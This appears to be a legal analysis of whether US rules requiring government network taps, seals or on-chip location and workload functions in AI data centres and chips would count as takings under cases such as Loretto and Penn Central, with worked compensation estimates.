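Suppose Congress requires the operator of every large data centre in the United States to accept a government-owned network tap in each rack. The operator can't move or unplug the taps, and the law sets no removal date.

*Loretto* governs the tap because it is a fixed object that somebody else owns, and it excludes the operator from the space it fills, as the monitoring wells in *Hendler* did. A server rack is personal property, but since *Horne* that makes no difference to a physical taking. If no licence condition applies, the tap is very probably a per se taking. The exception for lawful searches is a weak defence, because no court is known to have extended it to equipment that stays indefinitely.

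Who holds the takings claim depends on where the monitoring device is installed. In a colocation centre, a tap fixed to a customer's server would occupy the customer's property, while an inspectors' camera on the ceiling would occupy the operator's.

Inspectors could avoid the per se claim by watching footage from the operator's existing cameras, because they would have no equipment of their own in the hall. The operator could still object to constant observation under the Fourth Amendment, and footage of an unusual cooling system might reveal a trade secret.

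A seal is harder to classify. The tiny space it takes up does not matter under *Loretto*, but its main effect is to stop operators from opening their own racks unnoticed. If they may open a rack whenever they like as long as they report it, a court could reasonably treat the seal as part of a rule on how to use the rack. If a court did find a taking, it would have little compensation to award.

Suppose instead that the law makes the operator buy a tap from any approved supplier and keep it running. Footnote 19 of *Loretto* points to the *Penn Central* test, because the operator owns the tap and can choose, move and replace it. If a tap costs $3,000 and the server it monitors is worth $300,000, the cost is 1 per cent of the server's value and a smaller share of the data centre's, so the operator would almost certainly lose.

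As with the solvent company's sensor, that prediction is less certain if officials control the tap so closely that the operator's ownership is little more than nominal.

Either tap could also lead to a trade-secret claim. Random samples of network traffic may contain pieces of a model's weights or a customer's data, so the law should require either that the samples be kept confidential or that the tap check them on site and send out only the result.

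### A function in the chip

A law could instead require chip designers to build a location or workload function into every new chip. This is the easiest of the four cases for the government to defend. Nobody else's property enters the designer's premises, and the law regulates how to make a product, like a rule that cars must have seat belts. The designer could challenge the cost under the *Penn Central* test, but would need to show a very large loss.

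The designer might have a stock of finished chips without the function. Even a ban on selling them might not be a taking. In *Andrus v. Allard*, the owners of eagle feathers received no compensation, although a sales ban had removed nearly all of the feathers' market value. A requirement to add the function before sale would be milder than a ban if software could add it. If the chips needed a new circuit, the requirement would amount to a ban, and the designer would have a somewhat better claim.

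Later buyers have an even weaker takings claim. They know the function is there, own it along with the rest of the chip, and can pay less if it makes the chip less useful. They might object to the reports it sends, but that is mainly a Fourth Amendment or trade-secret argument.

The same function is more troublesome if an update adds it to chips already sold. The owners bought chips that did not report to anyone, and the update would change them without the owners' agreement. The *Penn Central* test probably still applies, but the owners' expectations count for more in this case.

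The government's answer to a takings claim depends on where the chips are. Exporters and foreign data centres have reason to expect continuing control, because US export rules still apply to a product after it leaves the country. Under the November rule, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the use of their computing capacity changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A Texas company that bought chips to use in the state had less warning of such control.

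How an update is delivered also matters. If the law requires owners to install it by a certain date, they can choose when to do so and test the software first, which is close to an order to buy a smoke detector. If the manufacturer must send the update and the owner cannot decline it, an outsider has altered the owner's machine under government authority. The owner would then have a stronger argument under the third *Penn Central* factor, the character of the government's action.

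Suppose the function uses 1 per cent of the capacity of 10,000 chips, which the owner could rent out for $2 an hour each all year:

10,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 × 0.01 = $1.752 million

Under *Penn Central*, a loss of 1 per cent is far too small, even for an owner with strong expectations. The owner would probably lose, though this is less certain than for new chips. Under a per se rule, the owner would not have to show a large loss and might recover the whole $1.752 million a year. Owners therefore have good reason to argue that software can occupy a chip.

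### Can software occupy a chip?

The argument begins with *Loretto*, where the court held that it didn't matter how little space the cable took up on Jean Loretto's roof. A running program fills physical memory cells and uses processing time that the owner can't use for anything else. If the government requires the program to stay and forbids the owner to delete it, the owner has permanently lost part of a physical object, even if that part is only half a per cent of a chip's memory.

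The usual argument against treating a required update as a physical taking is that nothing tangible enters the chip. The update rearranges material already there, and the owner still possesses all of it. *Loretto* concerned a cable that belonged to someone other than the landlord, and the majority did not adopt her lawyer's suggestion that a signal could be enough for a taking. The *Cedar Point* majority also wrote about people physically entering land.

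The reply also has a practical advantage. Modern cars must run software that monitors their emissions systems, and that software occupies memory in the same sense. If every such requirement were a per se taking, the government would owe some compensation to the owner of nearly every regulated machine.

In *Cablevision Systems Corp. v. FCC* (2009), a cable company challenged an order from regulators to carry a local television station's channel. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found no physical occupation of the company's equipment, even though the channel took up capacity the company could have used for another. The decision is probably the best precedent for the government, although monitoring software stays on the chip, unlike a television signal, which passes through the network.

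Owners can find some support in cases about unwanted email. In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), a federal court in Ohio held that bulk emails that used up storage and processing power on an internet company's computers could be a trespass to personal property. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court found no trespass when a former employee emailed thousands of Intel's staff, because his messages did not damage or impair the computers.

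These were private disputes, so they don't decide what counts as a taking. The size of the burden also matters in them, but it does not under *Loretto*. If software counted as an occupation only when it noticeably slowed the chip, courts would need to measure the slowdown, and the per se rule would lose the simplicity that Justice Marshall valued.

A better dividing line may be who controls the software. A program the owner installs and runs to produce a required report is part of the owner's own operations. A right for officials to load and run their own programs on the owner's chips is closer to an access right. In an example from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, taps that could also upload data might check that most of a cluster's memory held particular data at a given moment, such as random numbers the verifier had supplied.

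During that check, the owner could not use most of the cluster's memory. The owner could plausibly compare this to the government taking over the machines for a few minutes, and the comparison would be stronger if the government had a right to repeat the check at any time. A court might still decline to extend *Cedar Point* beyond physical entry, but the owner's argument is much better here than against a small program that reports a chip's location.

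### Is an export licence a benefit?

An export licence is probably a benefit that can carry a monitoring condition. The Hornes were selling raisins within the United States, which Chief Justice Roberts did not consider a special benefit, but foreign trade has long had less protection. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court wrote that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations.

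Current practice fits this view. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for Congress, does not count new licence requirements as "mandates" under the law on estimating the costs of legislation, because applicants for licences to export advanced AI chips have no presumption of approval. That law does not concern takings, but the reasoning is similar, since the government may refuse the licence and the exporter therefore gains something by receiving it.

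The condition must still pass the nexus and proportionality test. A location check should pass easily. The government restricts chip exports because the chips may end up in the wrong country, and the check addresses that danger with little burden on the owner. A workload report is harder to justify on the same ground, since it reveals more about the customer and less about where the chip is. But it might be justified as a condition of a licence meant to stop restricted companies from renting computing power. A condition requiring the exporter to monitor all the chips it uses at home would probably fail, because those chips are not leaving the country.

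An exporter, like a developer with a licence, can accept conditions only for itself. A customer would therefore have to agree separately to government equipment in its data centre, normally in the contract of sale. The 2024 programme avoided this problem because the data centre operator applied for approval and received the conditions directly.

The Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to require some companies that don't need a licence to make, sell or transfer chips to supply information on request. The licence exception can't justify that duty, but it probably isn't needed, because handing over readily available records gives nobody else a right to enter the company's property. Keeping the information confidential would answer most objections about trade secrets.

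Purely domestic use is different because a company does not normally need a federal licence to buy AI chips and run them in the United States. Congress could not make a government-owned tap a condition of an export licence, so the tap would be fully exposed to a claim under *Loretto*. Congress could create a domestic licence for very large data centres. Operators would then make an argument like the Hornes', that running computers is ordinary business, and the government would have to show that the tap addressed a danger from those particular sites. Requiring operators to buy their own taps would avoid most of that dispute.

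### The price of a rack

Data centres often charge for space according to how much electrical power it comes with. Assume that an empty rack can supply 40 kilowatts and that the market price is $180 per kilowatt a month. If the government's equipment filled the whole rack, a fair rent would be:

40 × $180 × 12 = $86,400 a year

A single tap would need far less. If it took one of the rack's 42 shelf positions, an equal share of the rent would be about $2,057 a year. If rent were charged by power instead and the tap drew 0.1 kilowatts, its share would be $216 a year.

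The better figure depends on what the operator runs short of. AI servers use so much power that a rack may reach its electrical limit before its shelves are full. The tap then costs the operator little more than the electricity it uses. If the tap kept out a server that the operator would otherwise have installed, the higher figure would be more reasonable, and perhaps still too low.

Across 2,500 racks, the two methods give about $5.1 million and $540,000 a year. The choice of method would therefore matter to a government planning a large programme, even though the sum per rack is small.

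The figures change completely if officials take over a rack with the operator's chips still in it. At the earlier price of $2 an hour, 72 chips would rent for about $1.26 million a year:

72 × 8,760 × $2 = $1,261,440

An operator could not normally claim that sum as lost profit just because a tap had displaced a server. But if the government had taken the chips for a year, their fair rent would be the natural measure of compensation.
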